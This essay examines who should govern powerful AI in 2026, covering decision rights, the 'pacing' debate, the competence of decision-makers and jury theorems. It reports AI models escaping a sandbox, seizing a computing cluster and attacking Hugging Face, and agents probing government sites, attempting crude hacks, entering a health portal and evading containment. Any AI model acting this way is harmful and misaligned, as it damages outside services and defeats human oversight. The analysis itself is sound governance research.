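# Who should govern powerful AI when decision-makers have limited competence

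## Which decisions about powerful AI must be made, and who makes them now?

Powerful AI means AI systems that can do at least much of the work of skilled people, so errors in governing them could harm whole societies. Somebody has to decide whether to build such systems, who may use them and when to stop. The candidates are companies, governments, independent experts, ordinary citizens, international bodies and, in some recent proposals, AI systems themselves. All of them have limited knowledge and fallible judgement, so the question of who should govern powerful AI is largely about how to get decent decisions from decision-makers who will often be wrong.

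Some writers define "powerful" more strictly. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short summary of an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists five properties: the system is smarter than top humans in most domains, can act alone over long stretches, can use digital tools, can coordinate many copies of itself, and is much faster than people. The looser definition is more useful for governance because a system can do serious harm while falling well short of this standard.

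A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, followed by Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The frontier moves with every release, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have set different ones. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth as much. The US federal government uses a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. A developer can work out for itself whether it meets the California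 or EU threshold, but it has to ask the federal government whether its model counts.

### Six decisions

The main decisions come up at different points in a model's life:

- Whether to train a model, and how large to make it. Developers commit the money and the computing power before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.
- Whether to use it inside the company. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment), took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. No customer had access to those models yet.
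- Whether to release it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it later. A company that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot.
- Who gets access. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to defenders it had picked itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*, calls this the responsible version of letting the labs police themselves.
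- What values to give it: what the model should refuse, whose instructions should count for more, how it should weigh one harm against another.
- Whether to pause or slow down. Any company can stop its own work. Stopping everybody's work is a different decision, and a much harder one to assign.

A decision right is the recognised power to make one of these decisions. Two bodies can share a right, as when a company proposes a release and a regulator can veto it. The body that formally holds a right may not be the one that uses it, and in the United States the gap between formal and actual control became wide in 2026.

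### Competent, well-motivated, entitled

People who argue about whether a particular body should decide tend to conflate three questions: whether it is competent, whether its motives are good, and whether it is entitled to decide. Competence means having the knowledge, judgement and capacity to act needed to reach good decisions in the domain. Philosophers discuss the third question as one of legitimacy, meaning a decision-maker's right to rule, which is distinct from whether its decisions are correct.

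Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently explained why OpenAI's approach to strict safety guardrails differs from Anthropic's. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. This objection would stand even if Altman knew as much as anyone about what the models can do and had the public's interest at heart, because it concerns who bears the risk and whether they had any say. Electing someone to make the choice, however, wouldn't teach them how a model behaves.

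The remedies differ too. Better information can help an honest but ignorant decider. It makes a decider with bad motives more dangerous.

### Who holds the decision rights in December 2026

In the United States, law and practice now differ. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The legal site Just Security pointed out that a president cannot create such a requirement without an existing or new statute.

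Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW.

While they were still in force, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it did not want this to become the long-term default. The restrictions went further than the company had expected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each customer and that the model launched with around 20 partners. The broad release was approved in July.

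Think tanks on the left and right drew the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress, on the left, called the result de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) on the right, had already described it as an involuntary preapproval regime. The description fits what happened over the summer, though it rests on two episodes and a framework that few outsiders have seen. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one of the framework's terms in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the document in August without publishing it. It was still secret when Conner (2026) wrote about it on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions*, so a developer may face a veto based on standards the public cannot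 read.

The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its complaint is that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, and secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the action was motivated by security or by a grudge.

State laws, by contrast, require developers to disclose information but let them decide whether to go ahead. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published rules for what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. California also requires the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

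The EU gives its regulator more formal power, but most of it applies after a model is released. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the 10²⁵ threshold, but it doesn't need approval to launch the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer doesn't comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

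In the United Kingdom, no Act of Parliament lets a minister or regulator block the release of a frontier model because of what it can do. The country's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement.

China comes closest to requiring a true licence for AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services able to shape public opinion. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and allow regulators to suspend a service. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank wary of Washington adopting a similar system, describes this as a state veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output. But Article 2 of the Measures exempts research and internal use that don't reach the public.

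| Decision | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Company | Company, with notice to the Commission above the threshold | Company | Company |
| Use it internally | Company; California requires risk summaries | Company, for the most part | Company | Company |
| Release it | Company in law; in practice the federal government can delay it | Company; the Commission can later seek withdrawal or recall | Company; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | State, for public services that need a filing |
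| Limit access | Company; the Commerce Department can bar foreign nationals | Company; the Commission can seek restrictions | Company | State, for public services; otherwise company |
| Set its values | Company; federal agencies can set terms for what they buy | Company, outside the practices the AI Act bans | Company, within general law | Company, within state content rules |
| Pause | Each company for itself | Each company for itself; the Commission can seek a model's removal from the market | Each company for itself | Each company for itself; the state can suspend a public service |

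The first two rows are nearly the same in every column. Four quite different legal systems leave training and internal use to the developer, and public authority mostly begins when a product reaches customers. (The Chinese entries follow the published rules, but a government that can suspend a company's product presumably has considerable informal influence over the rest.) That arrangement makes more sense if the danger lies in what customers do with a model than if it starts inside the laboratory, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. As the last row shows, nobody holds a recognised right to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

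### How the question came to a head in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter about that missing right, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later over 1,300, according to IFP. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that any company or country that slows down alone is put at a competitive disadvantage. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a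 slowdown itself.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, but the term is vague, as IFP pointed out. When IFP's researchers examined each of the letter's claims, they found empirical support for the claim that automation is advancing. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with similar time. In August it was less clear whether this had sped up AI progress as a whole, because Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend since Mythos, while those of the independent group Epoch AI did not. The claims that automation is dangerous and that pacing is a good response rested more on qualitative argument. Under IFP's own version of pacing, governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a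 threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

On September 12 Amodei went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The essay sets out three steps:

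1. Each company gives outside evaluators (people or bodies that test AI models and report on their abilities and risks) the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

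Amodei said that pacing means taking long enough to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training. He saw little merit in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers could not learn much about the risks from the weak models of the time. He argued that there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman agreed the same day. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called pacing a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI and promised evaluators the same access. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Elon Musk endorsed the call, and that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law with the power to block unsafe models. People who held nearly every right in the American column were asking the government to take a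 share. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw the call as a plan to concentrate power in Anthropic. He may be right about whom such rules would favour, but the risk could still be real. President Trump threatened criminal and regulatory action against companies that slowed down, then on September 29 hosted their leaders to sign a voluntary safety accord.

By the end of November, the debate had turned to what a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A day later, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*,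 called for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Much of their disagreement comes from different guesses about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe.

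## How competent are the people who decide?

Neither Amodei nor Lifland has a track record of predicting how long safety research will take. Most people with a say over powerful AI don't have one either. Researchers have measured parts of their competence, but very unevenly. Forecasters have years of scored predictions, while the evidence on legislators consists mainly of interviews and CVs.

A decision can go wrong in four ways. Ignorance means lacking facts that somebody else has. Random error means equally well-informed people give different answers, some too high and some too low. Shared bias pushes a whole group in the same direction and produces correlated errors, which are mistakes that several decision-makers tend to make together because they share information, incentives or assumptions. Poor judgement about values means understanding what an option will do but misjudging whether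 it is worth having. A briefing can cure ignorance, but it may not do much for somebody's values. Averaging many people's guesses reduces random error but does nothing about shared bias.

### Legislators and officials

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors, when asked, said they never or hardly ever use AI. Several hold senior posts. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI".

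The reporters spoke to the politicians they could reach, so readers can't tell from their article what share of Congress avoids the technology. They also found keen users. Bobby Scott, who is 79, uses AI every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

Using AI is different from understanding it. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that nobody needs to take heroin to know that it should be regulated. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more than the software's. Pallone's comparison applies to the decision whether to regulate at all, but most choices in a frontier AI law are more detailed, and a legislator whose knowledge of AI is two years out of date may write rules suited to much weaker systems. Ministers need not be specialists, since governments employ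 specialists to test models, but someone involved in the decision has to know what to ask them.

State legislatures have the same shortage. Shields and Eje (2026), in *Report Release*, summarise a Rutgers University project that updated a database of every state legislator with a background in science, technology or health care. There are few such legislators, and very few have any background in AI. Shields and Eje would like more scientists to run for office, but they also recommend employing people with technical knowledge as legislative staff and in other offices. The second idea looks more practical, because staff can stay on when legislators lose their seats.

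Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions for it, under a board split equally between the two parties. The office produced around 750 reports. The Republican majority elected in 1994 stopped funding it, and it closed in September 1995, when it had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work, and an outside fellowship programme, TechCongress, places technologists in congressional offices.

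None of this measures how well Congress decides. A legislature full of engineers could still pass a bad law, and the closure of an advisory office is weak evidence about the quality of the laws that followed. But when the office closed, members lost a source of advice that had no commercial interest in their decisions.

### Experts and forecasters

Replacing politicians with experts would help only if experts were good at the judgements in question. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on possible outcomes. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results from 284 experts and more than 80,000 forecasts. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists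 were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read people from outside it. The best forecasters drew on many partial explanations and held each one tentatively, while those with a single big theory tended to do worst.

But some people are reliably better than others. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Such tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

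The project called its most accurate forecasters superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about a later survey project that includes many of them, cites work by Mellers and colleagues showing that they stayed accurate over several years. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this.

Geopolitical questions that can be settled within months are very different from questions about powerful AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, posed harder questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with experts on various threats to humanity. Participants competed in teams for cash prizes, and the organisers hoped that debate would lead the two groups to a common view. The groups still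 disagreed at the end, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. Once 38 questions had answers, the organisers scored the forecasts on them and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

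| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 2.3% for that event gets 0.95, a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, and an uninformed guess of 50% gets 0.25.

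A single miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, though they count for less than four separate tests because all four questions tracked the same progress in language models. The superforecasters' average probability across the four outcomes was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. Both were too low, which suggests a shared bias, and the midpoint of about 17% is still far too low.

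The same people who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technologies, so their bias wasn't a general pessimism about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in each case, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technologies. Perhaps people who work in a field tend to be optimistic about it, in which case the experts' advantage on AI may owe as much to enthusiasm as to insight.

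Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own domain and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters were less accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, much as Tetlock's experts had been twenty years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A rule of "no change" does well on such questions but cannot predict when a sudden, large change will happen.

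The most accurate short-run forecasters disagree about the long-run dangers, so a government can't settle the question by listening to them. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, which means that someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can have as good a record as someone who thinks the idea is silly.

Superforecasters' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) changed considerably between 2022 and 2026. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that used a stricter and more detailed test. A commercial system counted as AGI only if it outperformed the 90th-percentile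 professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group in 2022, expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts, with a median date of 2047 rather than 2050.

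Experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A policy built around either date would need to work even if that date were off by a quarter of a century.

The panel also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would matter by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 8 meant a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An ideal forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because the forecast should already include any foreseeable change. One upward revision is weak evidence on its own, but together with the misses of 2022 it suggests that these groups have been slow to recognize how fast AI is advancing.

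Their shorter-range forecasts look slow too. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time the task takes a skilled human. For an 80% success rate, the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, and METR had been measuring doubling times in months.

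More data may not settle how much automating AI research will speed up progress, which is the question that matters most for pacing. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, gathered people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss this automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting a much earlier plateau. The camps started from different assumptions about how research works, so each could interpret the same new evidence as consistent with its own view. They did agree that an explosive acceleration was possible and worth preparing for now. A government can act on that agreement without knowing which camp is right, but it would still have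 to decide how much to give up in order to prepare.

Governing takes skills that forecasting scores don't measure. Tournament forecasters are given clearly worded questions with a date for the answer, but a regulator has to notice which questions need asking. It also has to predict what would happen if it blocked a model and what would happen if it didn't, and it can only ever check one of those forecasts against events. It then has to get a reluctant company or ministry to comply.

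### What developers know about their own systems

Developers see new models first and use them in their own research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues say that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures to learn how far that research has been automated. The companies therefore know much more about capabilities than the other candidates to govern AI, but that doesn't mean they know what their models are doing at any given moment.

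On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* (Bacon, 2026) reports that this happened over the summer. OpenAI said the agents had reached public Census Bureau data and public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The company found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to non-public information on the commission's sites.

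Outside researchers, several of them from the AI evaluation lab Transluce, found more. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. It also identifies two crude hacking attempts, both of which failed. In one, agents tried to make a Department of Education site run database commands by putting them in a request. The researchers used public records from a website-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests. They found no case in which an agent obtained anything that wasn't already public, and they could not clearly trace some of the activity to OpenAI.

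Accounts differ on who first noticed the intrusions. The policy writer Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, says that OpenAI missed them and Transluce found them. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the activity in its own continuing review, and that Transluce added new details about agents already identified and reported further incidents. NPR's account rests more directly on what the two organisations said. In both accounts, the public learned of the activity months late, and outsiders without access to OpenAI's systems could add to what the company had disclosed.

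In another case, an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. According to Görgen, the company learned of this in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on September 10. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reports that six independent investigations and data reviewed by Reuters showed agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. This was closer to spam than hacking, but the agents did get round restrictions meant to contain them.

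Ignorance explains only part of this. Görgen relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If that is right, the company acted as if it didn't know about a gap that some of its employees had pointed out, which shows that an organisation can be less competent than its own staff.

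We can't calculate an error rate from these incidents because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents it ran. The company says that most of the activity it has reviewed involved routine research on public web pages. Several developers have disclosed incidents of their own, but we can't use these disclosures to rank them, because a company that looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that doesn't look.

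The problem may also get worse. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to understand everything today's systems produce. If AI does more of the research, people will probably have less that they can read and less time to read it.

### What the public knows, and what it wants

Surveys about AI often mix up what people know with how they feel. The Pew Research Center tested knowledge fairly directly in December 2022, when it asked 11,004 American adults six questions about where everyday products use AI, and 30 percent answered all six correctly. The quiz is old, and someone who can spot AI in an email filter may still know nothing about the risks of a frontier model.

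Forecasting is a harder test. The 2022 tournament's organisers also collected predictions from a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its 3rd percentile, and much larger than any difference between experts and superforecasters. In the 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years after the experts' and nine after the superforecasters'. The public and the experts were much closer on a nearer-term question, how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, with medians of 3 and 3.4 hours.

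The same survey also measured attitudes toward AI. Of the public, 42% expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Most experts (58.3%) expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions. Among the public, 36.9% agreed and 39% thought people would get worse. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

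Whether people call AI's effects "positive" depends on what they expect AI to do, which changes they think are good, and to some extent who they think will benefit. It would therefore be a mistake to read the public's lower enthusiasm as ignorance. Two people can agree that AI will double economic output and end one of their careers, yet give different answers. Better information might change people's forecasts, but it doesn't give the better-informed person authority over the value judgments. A one-off survey can't show how far study and discussion would change citizens' views.

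### Judging well with unfamiliar power

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer scientist Wei Dai gives a reason why a decision-maker who has the facts, forecasts well and means no harm might still choose badly.

Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, a problem researchers call distributional shift. People can also construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a system into giving absurd answers. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, since people form their moral sense in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. If AI gives them great power very quickly, or puts them in situations unlike any before, their moral development may not keep up, and their values may then give "essentially random answers".

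Dai's scenario differs from the old worry that power corrupts, because nobody has to become greedy or cruel and the AI can be doing its best to help. An assistant that searches for what its user most wants could, in effect, be searching for the options that best exploit the user's weak spots, like a far more powerful version of an addictive game. It might sincerely respond to a request for moral advice with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

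One of Dai's examples quickly leads to questions that ordinary intuition can't answer. A player finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player switch it off? Does saving the game first make a difference if the player never intends to load it again? Does it matter whether identical creatures are living in other copies? Refusing to switch anything off isn't a safe default, since it could tie up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

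One objection is that reflection is dangerous and gut feeling protects against it. For example, a leader whose theory demands killing a whole class of people would do better to trust their revulsion. Dai accepts that reflection often goes wrong, but replies that instincts also come from narrow experience and can't be trusted far outside it. Dai has suggested using each as a check on the other, which seems sensible, although both could fail together in a really new situation.

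Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. Someone who uses AI to change another person's values can easily test whether it worked by checking whether the target now holds the desired view or behaves more usefully. Building an AI that protects people from this is harder because nobody has a clear way to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Cutting off outside contact would stop the manipulation, but also keep people from learning anything that might improve their values.

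Dai grants that new technologies would create some of these problems without AI, but argues that AI will probably speed up those technologies faster than anyone learns to handle them. The comparison between human values and a trained model is an analogy, and nobody has measured how close it is. A proper test is hard even to imagine, because scoring people's values would require agreement on which values are right. A good forecaster can help estimate how likely and how bad the harms of a trade like Altman's would be, but no later event will settle whether the trade itself was right. The difficulty is the same for a president, a laboratory head or a panel of citizens newly given a veto over a technology that nobody has governed before.

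## How does the way fallible people are organised change the result?

Every candidate for governing powerful AI makes mistakes, so an obvious response is to ask several of them instead of one. Whether this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes and on the rule for combining their opinions into a decision. Mathematicians and economists have studied both in deliberately simple models, most of which assume a yes-or-no question with a right answer. "Is this system too dangerous to release?" is roughly that kind of question, at least once people agree on what counts as too dangerous.

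### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose three people vote on whether an AI system is dangerous, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. All three are right with probability p³ and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.7, that comes to 0.784. With five voters it rises to 0.837, and with eleven to 0.922.

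Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to groups of any odd size. If voters are independent and equally good, and each is better than a coin toss, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty of being right. If each is worse than a coin toss, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and the majority of a very large group is almost sure to be wrong.

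According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), the classic version also assumes that there are only two options, that one is objectively correct, and that the voters all want the correct one, vote for what they believe, and each have their own independent information. The assumption that voters are equally able matters less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that very large groups still become almost certain to choose correctly if their members are better than a coin toss on average, although adding a weak member to a small, strong group can make it worse.

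Medical diagnosis is a fair test because the correct answer can usually be established. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined the diagnoses that doctors and medical students had made separately on the same online cases. Even groups of two did better than individual doctors, and accuracy rose with group size, up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields.

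The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone has seen the votes, their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right, but if the vote turns out to be 8–6, the chance is only 84.5%. An 8–6 vote is no better evidence than two such advisers agreeing, because the other twelve votes cancel out. A minister who hears only that "most of the panel" favoured a release therefore misses much of the information in the vote.

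### When everybody is wrong together

Now suppose voters face two equally common kinds of question, and nobody can tell in advance which kind they are facing. Each voter is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions, but 40% of the time on questions where the available evidence is misleading.

One person is then right 55% of the time. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 35.2% on misleading ones, an average of 56.8%. The second and third voters add less than two percentage points, whereas they would add more than eight if p were known to be 0.7. Adding more voters helps a little until there are eleven, when the majority is right 58.4% of the time. Beyond that, accuracy falls. A majority of 101 voters is right about 51% of the time, less often than one person, because a large group is nearly always right on ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on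 misleading ones.

A secret ballot wouldn't fix this, because the voters in the example already don't influence each other. Their errors are correlated because they all face the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other common causes, such as a shared methodology or shared hypotheses. It also describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which a group's reliability, as the group grows, approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way). In this version, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if the voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example breaks this condition, since a competence of 0.4 comes up half the time and 0.6 never does.

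Reviewers of a new AI system are in much the same position if they all work from the developer's test results. If the system behaves better in tests than in use, the results would mislead even ten careful reviewers, and their agreement would look reassuring.

A formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a rough measure of how much a group loses when its members' errors are correlated. If J experts make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the total above 2.

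*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to AI models, whose errors are much easier to collect than those of ministers. Nine models from seven developers each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Across 1,000 such items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

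All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave the methods access to the correct answers. The "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had said, so some of the models' shared errors may reflect a shared difference in how they read English. Even so, nine judges from seven companies can be much less varied than they look.

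A panel of AI specialists could easily share a bias, as experts and superforecasters did about AI progress in 2022, even though people may well be more varied than language models.

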